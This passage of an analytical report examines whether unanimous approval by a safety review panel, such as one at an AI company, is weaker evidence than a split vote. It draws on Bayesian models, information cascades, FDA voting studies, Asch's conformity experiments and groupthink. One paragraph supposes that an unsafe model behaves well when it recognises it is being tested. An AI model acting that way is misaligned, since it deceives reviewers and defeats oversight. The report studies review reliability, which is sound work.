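| 9–0 | 22 | 95.7% | 8.7% |
| 8–1 | 101 | 99.0% | 2.0% |
| 7–2 | 325 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| 6–3 | 62 | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| 5–4 | 4 | 80.0% | under 0.1% |

The best result for the company is a 7–2 vote, and even 6–3 is stronger evidence of safety than 9–0. If each honest reviewer approves 80% of safe systems, a safe system should get about seven approvals from a panel of nine, whereas a compromised panel should give eight or nine. Two objections are therefore what we would expect from an honest panel reviewing a safe system, and they would be very unusual from a compromised one.

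As with the earlier hidden fault, nine approvals are a reason to trust the review less, but they still raise the probability that the system is safe. Here, the probability that the panel is compromised rises from 1% to about 9%.

### When unsafe systems get worse reviews

So far we have assumed that the panel is equally likely to fail for safe and unsafe systems. That may be too generous to the panel. A company that wants to launch a flawed model may put pressure on the reviewers. An unsafe model may also be more likely than a safe one to behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which would mislead all the reviewers at once.

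Suppose, then, that the review fails for 1% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, and that a failed panel always approves. The likelihood ratio becomes

L(n) = [0.99pⁿ + 0.01] / [0.95(1 − p)ⁿ + 0.05]

| Reviewers, all approving | Ratio if each is right 80% of the time | Ratio if each is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 19.4 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 18.3 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 14.8 |
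| 320 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the ratio falls below 1 at fifteen reviewers. For panels of that size or larger, unanimous approval lowers the probability that the system is safe. As the panel grows, the ratio approaches 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, because nearly every unanimous vote comes from a failed review, and failed reviews are five times as common for unsafe systems. If the system had a 50% chance of being safe before the review, a ratio of 0.2 would reduce that chance to about 17%.

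With reviewers who are right 99% of the time, the turning point is 320 reviewers, more than any company is likely to use. The failure rates are the same in both columns, but fifteen of the better reviewers would all approve a safe system 86% of the time, compared with less than 4% for fifteen of the weaker ones. On these figures, unanimity counts against safety only when honest reviewers would all approve a safe system less than about 4% of the time, a threshold roughly equal to the difference between the two failure rates.

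So the argument depends on how often honest reviewers would split over a safe system. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, gives an example in the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016). Thirteen witnesses who only glimpsed a criminal should not all pick the same person. If the criminal had held them hostage for a month, one would expect them to agree. A safety review can be like either case. Nine people who check whether a model refuses a fixed list of requests should all get the same answer, but they should differ when they estimate how it will behave in untested situations, and the company should ask why if they don't.

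The strong claim is hard to establish for a panel of nine, even on difficult questions. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and the review fails for 1% of safe systems, it would have to fail for more than 14% of unsafe systems before nine approvals counted against safety. Some reviews might be that bad, but unanimity alone doesn't show that they are.

### Invented failure rates

One objection is that all of these failure rates are made up. Gunn and colleagues admit they chose the 95% figure for biased trials arbitrarily, and that their curves for the Sanhedrin are probably not exactly right because judges talk to one another. They suspect failure rates below 1% are too optimistic for line-ups, but they don't have a measured rate. Someone who believed that only one review in a million fails could accept every formula above and still trust a 9–0 vote more than an 8–1 vote.

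One of their examples does start from data. Computers often check whether a large number is prime with a test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of a mistake to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But computer memory occasionally flips a bit, and Gunn and colleagues assume there is at least one bit whose flip would make the program accept every number it checks. Using Google's figures on memory errors, they put the chance of this happening in a month at about 2.6 in ten trillion, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the chance of error expected after 64 tests. Repeating the test more times would therefore add almost no reliability unless someone also fixed the memory errors.

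In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates how often panels of AI judges agree on a false claim. If safety panels were compromised 5% of the time, the ratio for nine approvals in the table above would drop from 22 to about 5, little better than a single honest reviewer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) treats unanimity as a warning among AI agents that look for software flaws, but bases this on only two cases. Nobody has a figure for how often human reviewers at AI companies are all wrong together.

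A rough guess at the failure rate can still be useful, because it limits how strongly unanimity can support safety. In Dewan's formula the numerator can't be more than 1 and the denominator can't be less than *c*, so the ratio can't exceed 1/*c*. If one review in a hundred fails in this way, no unanimous panel can have a ratio above 100, however large or expert it is. A company that starts from even odds and wants to be 99.9% sure of safety would have to believe that no more than about one review in a thousand fails in this way, which few companies could show about their own reviews.

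### Staged dissent

Dewan's answer to the problem of token objections is partly that a larger bench costs more to corrupt. In one of his examples, bribing a judge costs 1, staging a believable dissent costs 2 more, and a conviction is worth 10 to a corrupt ruler. On a bench of eight, the ruler can leave one judge alone, bribe the other seven and have one of those pretend to dissent, all for 9. On a bench of nine, the same plan costs 10 and is no longer worth it. Adding reviewers works less well at an AI company, where a single message about the launch date can put pressure on all of them at once.

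Dewan also shows that the result can survive some faking. In his simpler model, with nine reviewers and a 1% chance of a compromised panel, the ratio is 16,384 for an 8–1 vote and 16 for a 9–0 vote. If one compromised panel in ten stages an 8–1 vote, the 8–1 ratio falls to about 295. The lone objection loses most of its value, but it remains a better sign than unanimity until about 69% of compromised panels stage a dissent.

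A company could also get the result it wanted without faking anything, by choosing a panel with a friendly majority and letting the minority object. Dewan gives the example of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015, where the governing party appointed enough loyal judges to win and did not need to silence the rest. Readers who are suspicious only of unanimity would miss this, and a 7–2 vote from such a panel would wrongly reassure them.

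Louisiana used to let juries convict without being unanimous, and Innocence Project (2019) told the US Supreme Court about innocent people whom such juries had sent to prison. A later brief from Innocence Project New Orleans (2022) added eight exonerations, five of them after split verdicts. To tell whether split verdicts were less reliable than unanimous ones, we would need to know what share of all convictions were split. But these cases show that a jury with honest dissenters can still reach the wrong verdict, because the majority can outvote them.

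### From convictions to approvals

The Sanhedrin rule was about convictions, but the same reasoning applies to approvals in an AI safety review. In Dewan's model, whether a unanimous verdict is suspicious depends on which verdict someone might want to force and which mistake is worse. Ancient rulers were more likely to force convictions than acquittals, and executing an innocent person was the worse mistake. At an AI company, the commercial pressure is mostly towards release, and releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a safe one. Unanimous approval is therefore suspicious for the same reasons as unanimous conviction, while a unanimous vote to reject a model doesn't deserve the same suspicion.

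Gunn and colleagues, though, assume that half of all defendants are guilty, while a company may have good reason to think that 90% of the models that reach review are safe. In the nine-reviewer example, a 9–0 vote would then bring the probability of safety to 99.5%, and an 8–1 vote to 99.9%. That gap probably doesn't matter for a minor update, but for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a fivefold difference in the remaining risk is worth taking seriously.

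The Sanhedrin's rule required it to release a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict, even if he was a murderer. Baruch Epstein, a rabbi who disliked the rule, asked why the court didn't add judges or send the case to another court instead. An AI company that is uneasy about a unanimous approval can similarly add reviewers or send the model to another review team. If the model turns out to be safe, the company has lost only some time.

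## The view that what matters is how the agreement was reached

Sending a unanimously approved model to a second review team may achieve less than it seems to. If the second team hears that nine colleagues have already approved the model, its members have a good reason to approve it too, even if they would have had doubts on their own. Nine more approvals are much stronger evidence when the second team doesn't know about the first nine, though the company counts eighteen approvals either way.

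On the third view, a count of votes can be strong or weak evidence depending on what each reviewer knew and saw before voting, so a company that knows only that all nine reviewers approved can't tell which it has. The other two views partly allow for this, since Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters and Dewan's argument assumes some chance of a compromised panel. But neither explains how honest, sensible reviewers under no pressure can reach agreement that is nearly worthless as evidence. That can happen through an information cascade, which Dewan's model leaves out.

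### How a cascade starts

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year. In the standard model, people decide one after another whether to accept something. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right more often than not, and can see what the earlier people decided but not why.

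Suppose nine reviewers announce their verdicts in turn. They start from even odds that the system is safe, and each one's own evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. The first reviewer has only their own evidence to follow, so everyone else can infer it from the verdict.

If the first reviewer approves and the second also has good evidence, the second approves. If the second has bad evidence, the two pieces cancel out and the odds are even again. In the model, the second reviewer then flips a coin.

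Now suppose the first two reviewers have both approved. The first approval multiplies the odds of safety by 4. The second raises them less, because it may have come from a coin flip. After a first approval, the second reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds of safety are therefore 6 to 1 before the third reviewer looks at any private evidence. Bad evidence divides these odds by 4, which leaves 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the system is safe. The third reviewer should therefore approve whether the private evidence is good or bad.

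The fourth reviewer can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third approval. The odds are still 6 to 1, and the fourth reviewer and everyone after them approve for the same reason as the third. If the last seven reviewers had all found bad evidence, the vote would still be 9–0, although the nine pieces of evidence together would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 against safety.

Each of these reviewers has made the best guess available, and none is lazy or timid, but the group has discarded most of what its members know.

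It is easy to work out how often such a group ends up wrong. The first two reviewers start a run towards the right answer in 72% of cases and towards the wrong one in 12%. In the other 16% they split, and the third reviewer is back where the first one started. Of all the runs that form, 12 in 84 are therefore wrong, or about 14%. If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

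P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

which gives 37% when *p* is 60% and 6% when it is 90%. A single reviewer with 80% evidence is wrong 20% of the time, while a majority of nine independent reviewers is wrong 2% of the time. Voting in turn therefore wastes most of the benefit of having nine reviewers, and hiring more doesn't help.

The next table shows how much a 9–0 approval is worth as evidence under four procedures. In the second row, half the reviewers take earlier votes into account and the other half rely only on their own evidence.

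| How the nine verdicts came about | Safe systems approved 9–0 | Unsafe systems approved 9–0 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | about 1 in 2 million | 262,144 | over 99.999% |
| In turn, half willing to follow | 33% | 0.2% | 145 | 99.3% |
| In turn, all willing to follow | 72% | 12% | 6 | 86% |
| All copy the first reviewer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |

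Unanimous votes are most common in cascades, where they provide the least evidence. If a company doesn't know how its reviewers reached their verdicts, and thinks they were equally likely to have voted independently or in a full cascade, a 9–0 approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 7. This is close to the value for a cascade because most unanimous votes would come from cascades.

However, the agreement is fragile. One opposing published test result, as reliable as a reviewer's own evidence, would lower the odds from 6:1 to 1.5:1. The next reviewer would then have a reason to use private evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider what happens if people can see one another's evidence as well as their decisions. A long enough run of evidence against the majority's view will then change the group's decision, because everyone sees each new piece even if the person who found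 it went along with the majority.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model by asking participants to guess which of two urns was in use. They guessed one after another in groups of six. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, then announced a guess that everyone later in the line could hear, and earned money if it was correct. A draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that 29% of cascades will be wrong, only slightly better than the 33% error rate of one person guessing alone.

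Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses gave later participants a reason to follow. But people followed less reliably than the model predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that participants whose own draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, which must have been a mistake or a whim.

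Goeree and colleagues then ran much longer lines, of 20 or 40 people. Under the basic model, practically every line should have settled into a permanent cascade, but only 25 of 322 did. In the rest, somebody broke the run, and in 84% of breaks that person's own draw favored the other answer. Groups switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

So real agreement after the first two votes is stronger evidence than the model implies, because some people who had contrary evidence would have said so. But a panel of nine has far fewer chances to correct itself than a line of 40. Incentives also matter. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and observed substantial cascades in that version.

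Participants in these experiments knew exactly how reliable their evidence was and could not discuss it. Experts on a committee usually don't know their own error rate or anyone else's, and they may talk all day before they vote. The best evidence about such experts comes from a change of procedure at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Voting in turn at the FDA

The FDA decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. In difficult cases it consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and FDA staff, discuss the evidence and vote on set questions. The votes don't bind the agency, but Chan and Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that it follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones.

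Until mid-2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud one after another and could give their reasons as they voted. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote on whether to approve it said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Merck, its maker, withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing the danger. The agency also came under pressure over its committees, mainly because of members' financial ties to drug companies.

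Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted at the same time, at first mostly by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA said it wanted to stop early votes from influencing later ones, and cited research on "momentum" in sequential voting.

Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, found traces of such influence in the transcripts. In 2003, all 12 members of one committee voted that a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo was not a safety concern. One of them said that everyone's answer should be no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2005, a member of the same committee switched from no to yes because colleagues had voiced the same reservation, though nobody had resolved it. The switch changed the vote from 11–1 to 12–0,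 with one abstention. In 2001, the last of nine members to vote on another drug said it was fortunate to know that one more vote couldn't change the result.

However, members rarely changed their minds openly. Apart from one question on which a committee voted twice, Urfalino and Costa found only five switched votes, which they attributed to comments and renewed discussion during the voting. But we can't tell from transcripts how many members silently changed their minds before their turn came.

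### How many votes followed other votes

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to estimate that number. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panelists voted in turn on 375 of the questions and were unanimous on 48% of them. They voted simultaneously on the other 438 and were unanimous on 29%.

The average majority shrank much less, from 87% to 84% of the votes. Urfalino and Costa found a similar pattern in a smaller sample from six committees, with 38 votes before the change and 83 after. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, while non-unanimous majorities of at least 75% rose from 24% to 35%. Simultaneous voting seems mainly to have turned unanimous votes into large majorities. Most of the experts still agreed, presumably because the evidence clearly favored one side.

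The drugs that came up after 2007 may have been more controversial, so a drop in unanimity doesn't prove that members had been copying. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which every member has private evidence of varying strength. Some members rely only on that evidence, while others also consider the votes they have heard. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree when they can't follow anyone, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how much earlier votes influenced later ones.

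By their estimate, a member's private evidence pointed the wrong way 20% of the time, which happens to be the same rate as for the invented reviewers in this report. About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Yet only about 9% of the sequential votes were "herd votes", meaning the member would have voted differently without hearing the others. This figure is much lower because even willing members changed their vote only when the earlier votes contradicted their private evidence and that evidence was fairly weak.

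Even so, 9% is enough to change the tally substantially, because one changed vote can make a split panel unanimous. In Newham and Midjord's simulations of committees that began with even odds, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more willing to follow others than regular members were (55% against 38%). A company that brings in outside experts for a single review should probably not let them hear the staff vote first.

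In this model, committees also reach the right answer more often when they vote simultaneously. The advantage is largest when private evidence is weak, or when members treat every earlier vote as an independent judgement, even though those voters may have been following others. Newham and Midjord calculated this from the model and did not check the votes against what later happened to the drugs.

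### What the members talked about

Chan and Markou explain the drop in unanimity differently. They studied 1,091 votes at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that the share of unanimous results fell from about 45% to 26%. After they adjusted for differences between the meetings, such as the kind of product and the mix of members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

On Chan and Markou's account, the new rule changed meetings hours before anyone voted, because members knew from the start which voting procedure they would use. The two argue that members who must vote before hearing their colleagues vote and explain themselves have more reason to question them beforehand and find out what they know.

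To test this, they used software that places words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with similar words close together, and measured how widely the words used in each meeting were spread. The spread increased after 2007, and meetings with a wider spread were less likely to produce a unanimous vote. Members also spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of their questions directed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

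They estimate that wider discussion explains 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The rest, which could include less copying, was no longer statistically significant. On their model's scale, the total fall was 0.53 and the unexplained part was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.23. The data are therefore consistent with an unexplained part anywhere from zero to the whole fall.

Wide discussion may not be the cause of disagreement, because a drug that is difficult to evaluate gives a committee more to discuss and disagree about. If the FDA sent its committees harder cases after 2007, discussion would have widened and unanimity would have fallen regardless of the voting rule.

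Chan and Markou tried to rule out explanations like this. They controlled for signs of difficulty, such as special FDA designations. They looked only at the three years on either side of the change, compared meetings with the same chair, and looked separately at committees in which three quarters of the members had served both before and after the change. They also checked whether public interest in the committees had grown. Their findings held up, which makes a slow drift in membership or publicity an unlikely explanation. But every committee switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group that kept the old rule. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period.

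### Whether the recommendations improved

The FDA case is especially useful because the drugs' outcomes are public. Chan and Markou followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or if the FDA added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety label.

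| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning added | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell. An increase in rejections doesn't explain this, because committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it.

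The counts are small, though. If three of the six drugs withdrawn from the earlier group had stayed on the market, the withdrawal rates would have been 4.3% and 3.4%, and the difference would not have drawn attention. Harms from the later drugs have also had less time to appear.

Chan and Markou addressed the second problem with a survival model, which accounts for how long each drug has been on sale. Only the fall in first boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still suggested an improvement. The estimated rate of strengthened warnings was almost five times as high after the change, but this estimate was too uncertain to mean much.

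The model estimates that the risk of a first boxed warning was 94% lower after the change. That exact figure is not very reliable, because only 20 drugs received such a warning and the model has more than a dozen control variables. The raw fall, from 14 of 43 drugs to 6 of 68, is better evidence that something improved.

The committees may not have caused the rise in boxed warnings at approval. Before the change, 27 of the 70 drugs (39%) carried a boxed warning when they went on sale. Afterwards, 77 of 145 (53%) did. Chan and Markou take a warning at approval as a sign that the committee spotted the risk in time. But the agency had just been through the Vioxx scandal and might have put more warnings on new drugs regardless of how its committees voted.

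They could also measure only mistaken approvals. A good drug that a committee rejects seldom reaches the market, so no one can see how well it would have done.

None of this directly shows whether a unanimous approval is less reliable than a split one. Neither Chan and Markou nor Newham and Midjord compare the later records of drugs approved unanimously and drugs approved by split votes, which would best test Dewan's claim about 9–0 and 8–1 votes. The votes and the drugs' histories are public, so researchers could make this comparison. A simple version would mislead, because easy cases produce more unanimous votes and unanimously approved drugs might do better for that reason alone. A fairer test would be whether unanimous approvals became more reliable, relative to split ones, once members could no longer hear one another vote. Even that test might be inconclusive, because the sample includes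 only 11 withdrawals.

### Less influence or better discussion

The two research teams agree that simultaneous voting is better but disagree about why. Newham and Midjord think it stops members from following one another, while Chan and Markou think it makes them work harder in the discussion. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan rules out the explanation that members are influenced by what others say when they vote. This goes further than Chan and Markou's study, which leaves nearly half of the fall in unanimity unexplained.

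Newham and Midjord's study has the opposite weakness. Their model leaves out discussion and assumes that members' private evidence is equally good under both voting rules. If members heard a wider range of arguments after 2007, Newham and Midjord could have mistaken some of the resulting disagreement for an absence of herding. But their estimate also draws on the order of votes within meetings, and discussion before the voting can't easily explain why a member's vote depends on the votes just before it.

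Work on other FDA meetings gives each side some support. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled committees between 2007 and 2020 and estimated that halving or abolishing deliberation time would generally make their recommendations much less accurate. They did not study whether the voting rule had improved deliberation. Their model also assumes that members learn only from what presenters say in front of everyone, so it leaves out the private knowledge that Chan and Markou think simultaneous voting reveals.

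Members can also influence each other before the vote. *Can the Seating Arrangements of FDA's Advisory Panels Influence Voting Outcomes?* (Gaffney, 2013) reports on David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee's study of a panel on heart and circulation devices. In split votes, members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. Early speakers may have persuaded some of the others, which put them in the majority. If so, simultaneous voting doesn't remove their influence. But the study left out unanimous votes, so it can't show how often an early speaker persuaded everyone.

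An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell a panel that it will vote in turn, then ask for simultaneous written votes at the last moment. The members would have prepared and talked expecting to hear other votes first, but they couldn't follow anyone. If unanimity fell as far as it does on panels that knew about the written vote all along, influence would be the main cause, whereas if it hardly fell, the main cause would be discussion.

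An AI company can both prevent copying and improve the discussion by telling reviewers before the meeting that they will vote in writing, without seeing one another's verdicts. Announcing the vote only at the end may still prevent copying, but it comes too late to improve the discussion.

The dispute still affects how much evidence nine simultaneous approvals provide. If the benefit comes from reviewers influencing each other less, the approvals are closer to nine separate judgements, and multiplying their likelihood ratios is less of a mistake. If it comes from better discussion, each approval is better informed, but the ninth adds less to the other eight because the reviewers now share much of what they know.

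Urfalino and Costa describe the aim of the FDA's rule as sharing reasons while keeping judgements separate. On a safety panel that worked this way, whoever found a failed test would tell the others about it, and each member would then decide how serious it was without knowing the others' decisions.

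## Whether reviewers who disagree say so

Simultaneous voting stops FDA committee members from copying one another. But they still have to explain their votes afterwards, so a member who is afraid to stand alone has nearly as much reason to go along as before. That fear can lead a reviewer who believes a system is unsafe to keep quiet, though it plays no part in a cascade.

People who treat agreement as evidence of safety usually assume that a reviewer who raises no objection has none. To see how much depends on this, take nine independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and suppose that a reviewer who finds a fault keeps quiet about it with probability *q*. Some approvals are now sincere and some hide a doubt, and the likelihood ratio for nine of them becomes

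L = [(0.8 + 0.2q) / (0.2 + 0.8q)]⁹

| Doubters who keep quiet | Likelihood ratio of a 9–0 approval | Probability of safety from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262,144 | over 99.999% |
| 10% | about 15,800 | 99.99% |
| 25% | 884 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 38 | 97.5% |
| 75% | 4.7 | 82% |

If even a small share of doubters keep quiet, the evidence is much weaker, because four times as many reviewers have doubts when the system is unsafe. But the ratio stays above 1 as long as some doubters speak up and they are equally likely to keep quiet about safe and unsafe systems.

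### One voice against the group

*Opinions and Social Pressure*, by the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), reports the best-known measurements of this kind of silence. Groups of seven to nine male college students compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers in turn. All but one student in each group were working for Asch. In 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the one real participant, who sat near the end, answered after hearing most of them.

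People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students whom Asch put in this position accepted the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while some did nearly every time. Asch also varied the number of opponents and gave some students an ally.

| Who else answered | Wrong answers by the real participant |
|---|---|
| One person, who was wrong | 3.6% |
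| Two people, both wrong | 13.6% |
| Three people, all wrong | 31.8% |
| Seven people, all wrong | 37.1% |
| Fifteen people, all wrong | 31.2% |
| A wrong majority and one person who was right | about a quarter as many as with a unanimous majority |
| A wrong majority and one person who was even more wrong | 9% |

Opponents beyond the third put almost no extra pressure on the students. A single dissenter removed most of the pressure, and one who chose a worse line than the majority removed about as much as one who answered correctly. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's helped less, reducing the majority's effect by about a third.

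In one version of the experiment, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The students then gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally. When the ally left the room for an invented appointment with the dean, errors rose less. So if a reviewer raises an objection and then withdraws it under pressure, the other doubters may be no more willing to speak than if nobody had objected.

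In interviews afterwards, some of the students who gave in said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, so they had no disagreement to hide. Others went along even though they suspected that the group was following the first speaker or had been fooled by an optical illusion. Psychologists call going along in public *compliance* and a real change of mind *acceptance*, and try to tell them apart by letting some participants answer in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that this comparison is imperfect, partly because it is odd to answer privately while everyone else answers aloud. Still, Asch found in later work that people conformed much less when they could write their answers down, which suggests that many of them had known the right answer.

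The basic result has held up well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. But in an earlier experiment they describe, by Robert Baron and two colleagues, a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task and increased it on a hard one. A safety review is more like the hard task, so reviewers who badly want to be right may follow their colleagues more.

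*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that psychologists describe Asch's conformity experiments selectively, since about 68% of the answers given under group pressure were independent. The objection is fair, and the independent answers matter for a safety panel because one person who speaks up can make it easier for others to do the same.

Suppose we add this effect to the panel of nine. A doubter refuses to be the first to object 36.8% of the time, but once somebody has objected, everyone gets another chance to speak, and a doubter then stays silent only a quarter as often. Experiments on students judging lines can't establish the rates for safety experts, so only the pattern matters. A 9–0 approval then has a likelihood ratio of about 168, and an 8–1 approval has one of about 1,600, because the other eight could have objected without being alone. Ordinary reluctance to object first is enough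 to produce this ordering, whereas Dewan needed a compromised panel.

On these figures, a company that began 50% sure the system was safe could be 99.4% sure after a 9–0 vote. There would also be about a 55% chance that at least one of the nine reviewers was hiding a doubt.

### Doubts that everyone hides

The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when social pressure leads people to express a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures".

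A reviewer who thinks a model is unsafe but says nothing is self-censoring. Preference falsification goes further, because the reviewer votes to approve the model and praises its safeguards. To be convincing, they must also withhold the evidence behind their doubt, such as a failed test or a worrying transcript. Colleagues who would have taken that evidence seriously then approve the model in good faith.

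Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a small increase in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, he applied this argument to the fall of communism and argued that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

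Suppose all nine reviewers on a panel privately want to delay a model. One will object whatever the others do, another will object once one colleague has, a third once two colleagues have, and so on, so all nine end up objecting. If the boldest reviewer were slightly more cautious and also waited for one colleague to object, nobody would object first, and the panel would approve the model 9–0 even though all nine still wanted to delay it.

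The weakness of the idea is that anyone can use it to dismiss any consensus, because hidden opinions don't show up in the vote. A claim that reviewers are falsifying their preferences needs separate evidence, such as an anonymous survey whose results differ from the public vote. A company that only suspects hidden doubts should lower its confidence in the vote, but it can't count the suspicion as nine objections.

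### Groupthink and its critics

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis offered a more specific theory of what he called groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model. In this model, certain conditions produce a desire for agreement, which leads to symptoms of groupthink, then to defects in the decision, and finally to a low chance of success.

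| Part of the model | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group, which is necessary but not sufficient; isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no methodical procedures, members with similar backgrounds; stress from an outside threat, recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma |
| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, explaining away warnings, stereotyped views of outsiders, self-censorship, a false impression of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who keep bad news from the group |
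| Defects | Considering too few options and aims, not re-examining the preferred option or the rejected ones, a poor search for information, biased use of it, and no plan for failure |

Janis based his theory of groupthink largely on a handful of American foreign-policy decisions, such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and it found much less support when other researchers tested it. So it may not apply to a safety panel of close colleagues a week before a launch, even if the panel seems to fit his description well.

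Aldag and Fuller found "little support for the full groupthink model". The model's biggest problem was cohesiveness, the one condition Janis considered essential. In a 1977 experiment, teams whose leaders pushed their own view suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but whether the members already knew one another made no difference. In a 1985 experiment, members of teams that were not close censored themselves more, and a 1986 study linked closeness to less self-censorship and more dissent. This makes some sense, since it is often easier to tell a friend than a stranger that they are wrong.

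These experiments used students working on invented problems, and none tested the whole model, so they don't support it but don't refute it either. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) later reviewed the evidence in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* and, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, concluded that no research had supported Janis's original model. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* contrasts the hundreds of publications that cite the theory with the tens that report tests of it. It also cites an earlier review in which most studies found only partial support.

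Robert Baron, in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), concluded from the same failures that suppressed dissent and hasty agreement are much more common than Janis thought, and that they also occur in groups that are neither close nor under threat. If he is right, a company can't rule out these problems on its panel by pointing out that the members hardly know one another. It also can't conclude much from one or two symptoms, because good panels will often have them too. Janis himself required nearly all the symptoms, together with the conditions and the defects, before diagnosing groupthink.

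The most consistent finding is that teams discuss alternatives less when their leader shuts such discussion down, though this is partly true by definition. Someone judging a unanimous safety review would still learn more from asking whether the boss had already announced a preference than from asking whether the team gets along.

Critics also complained that researchers chose decisions for case studies because they had turned out badly, then looked for groupthink in them. In 1989, James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer did this with the official report on the space shuttle Challenger. They counted twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as statements that didn't, and the proportion that fitted rose in the last day before the launch. But as Aldag and Fuller point out, no statement showed whether the group was close-knit, and people naturally converge on an answer as a deadline approaches.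 Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that they had no comparison group.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, spoke with NASA by telephone. Unusually cold weather was forecast for the next morning's launch, and the engineers feared that it would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal in time, letting hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

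NASA managers attacked the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a few minutes to talk off the call, and the break lasted about half an hour.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident heard that, during those thirty minutes, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive said it was time for a management decision, and told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

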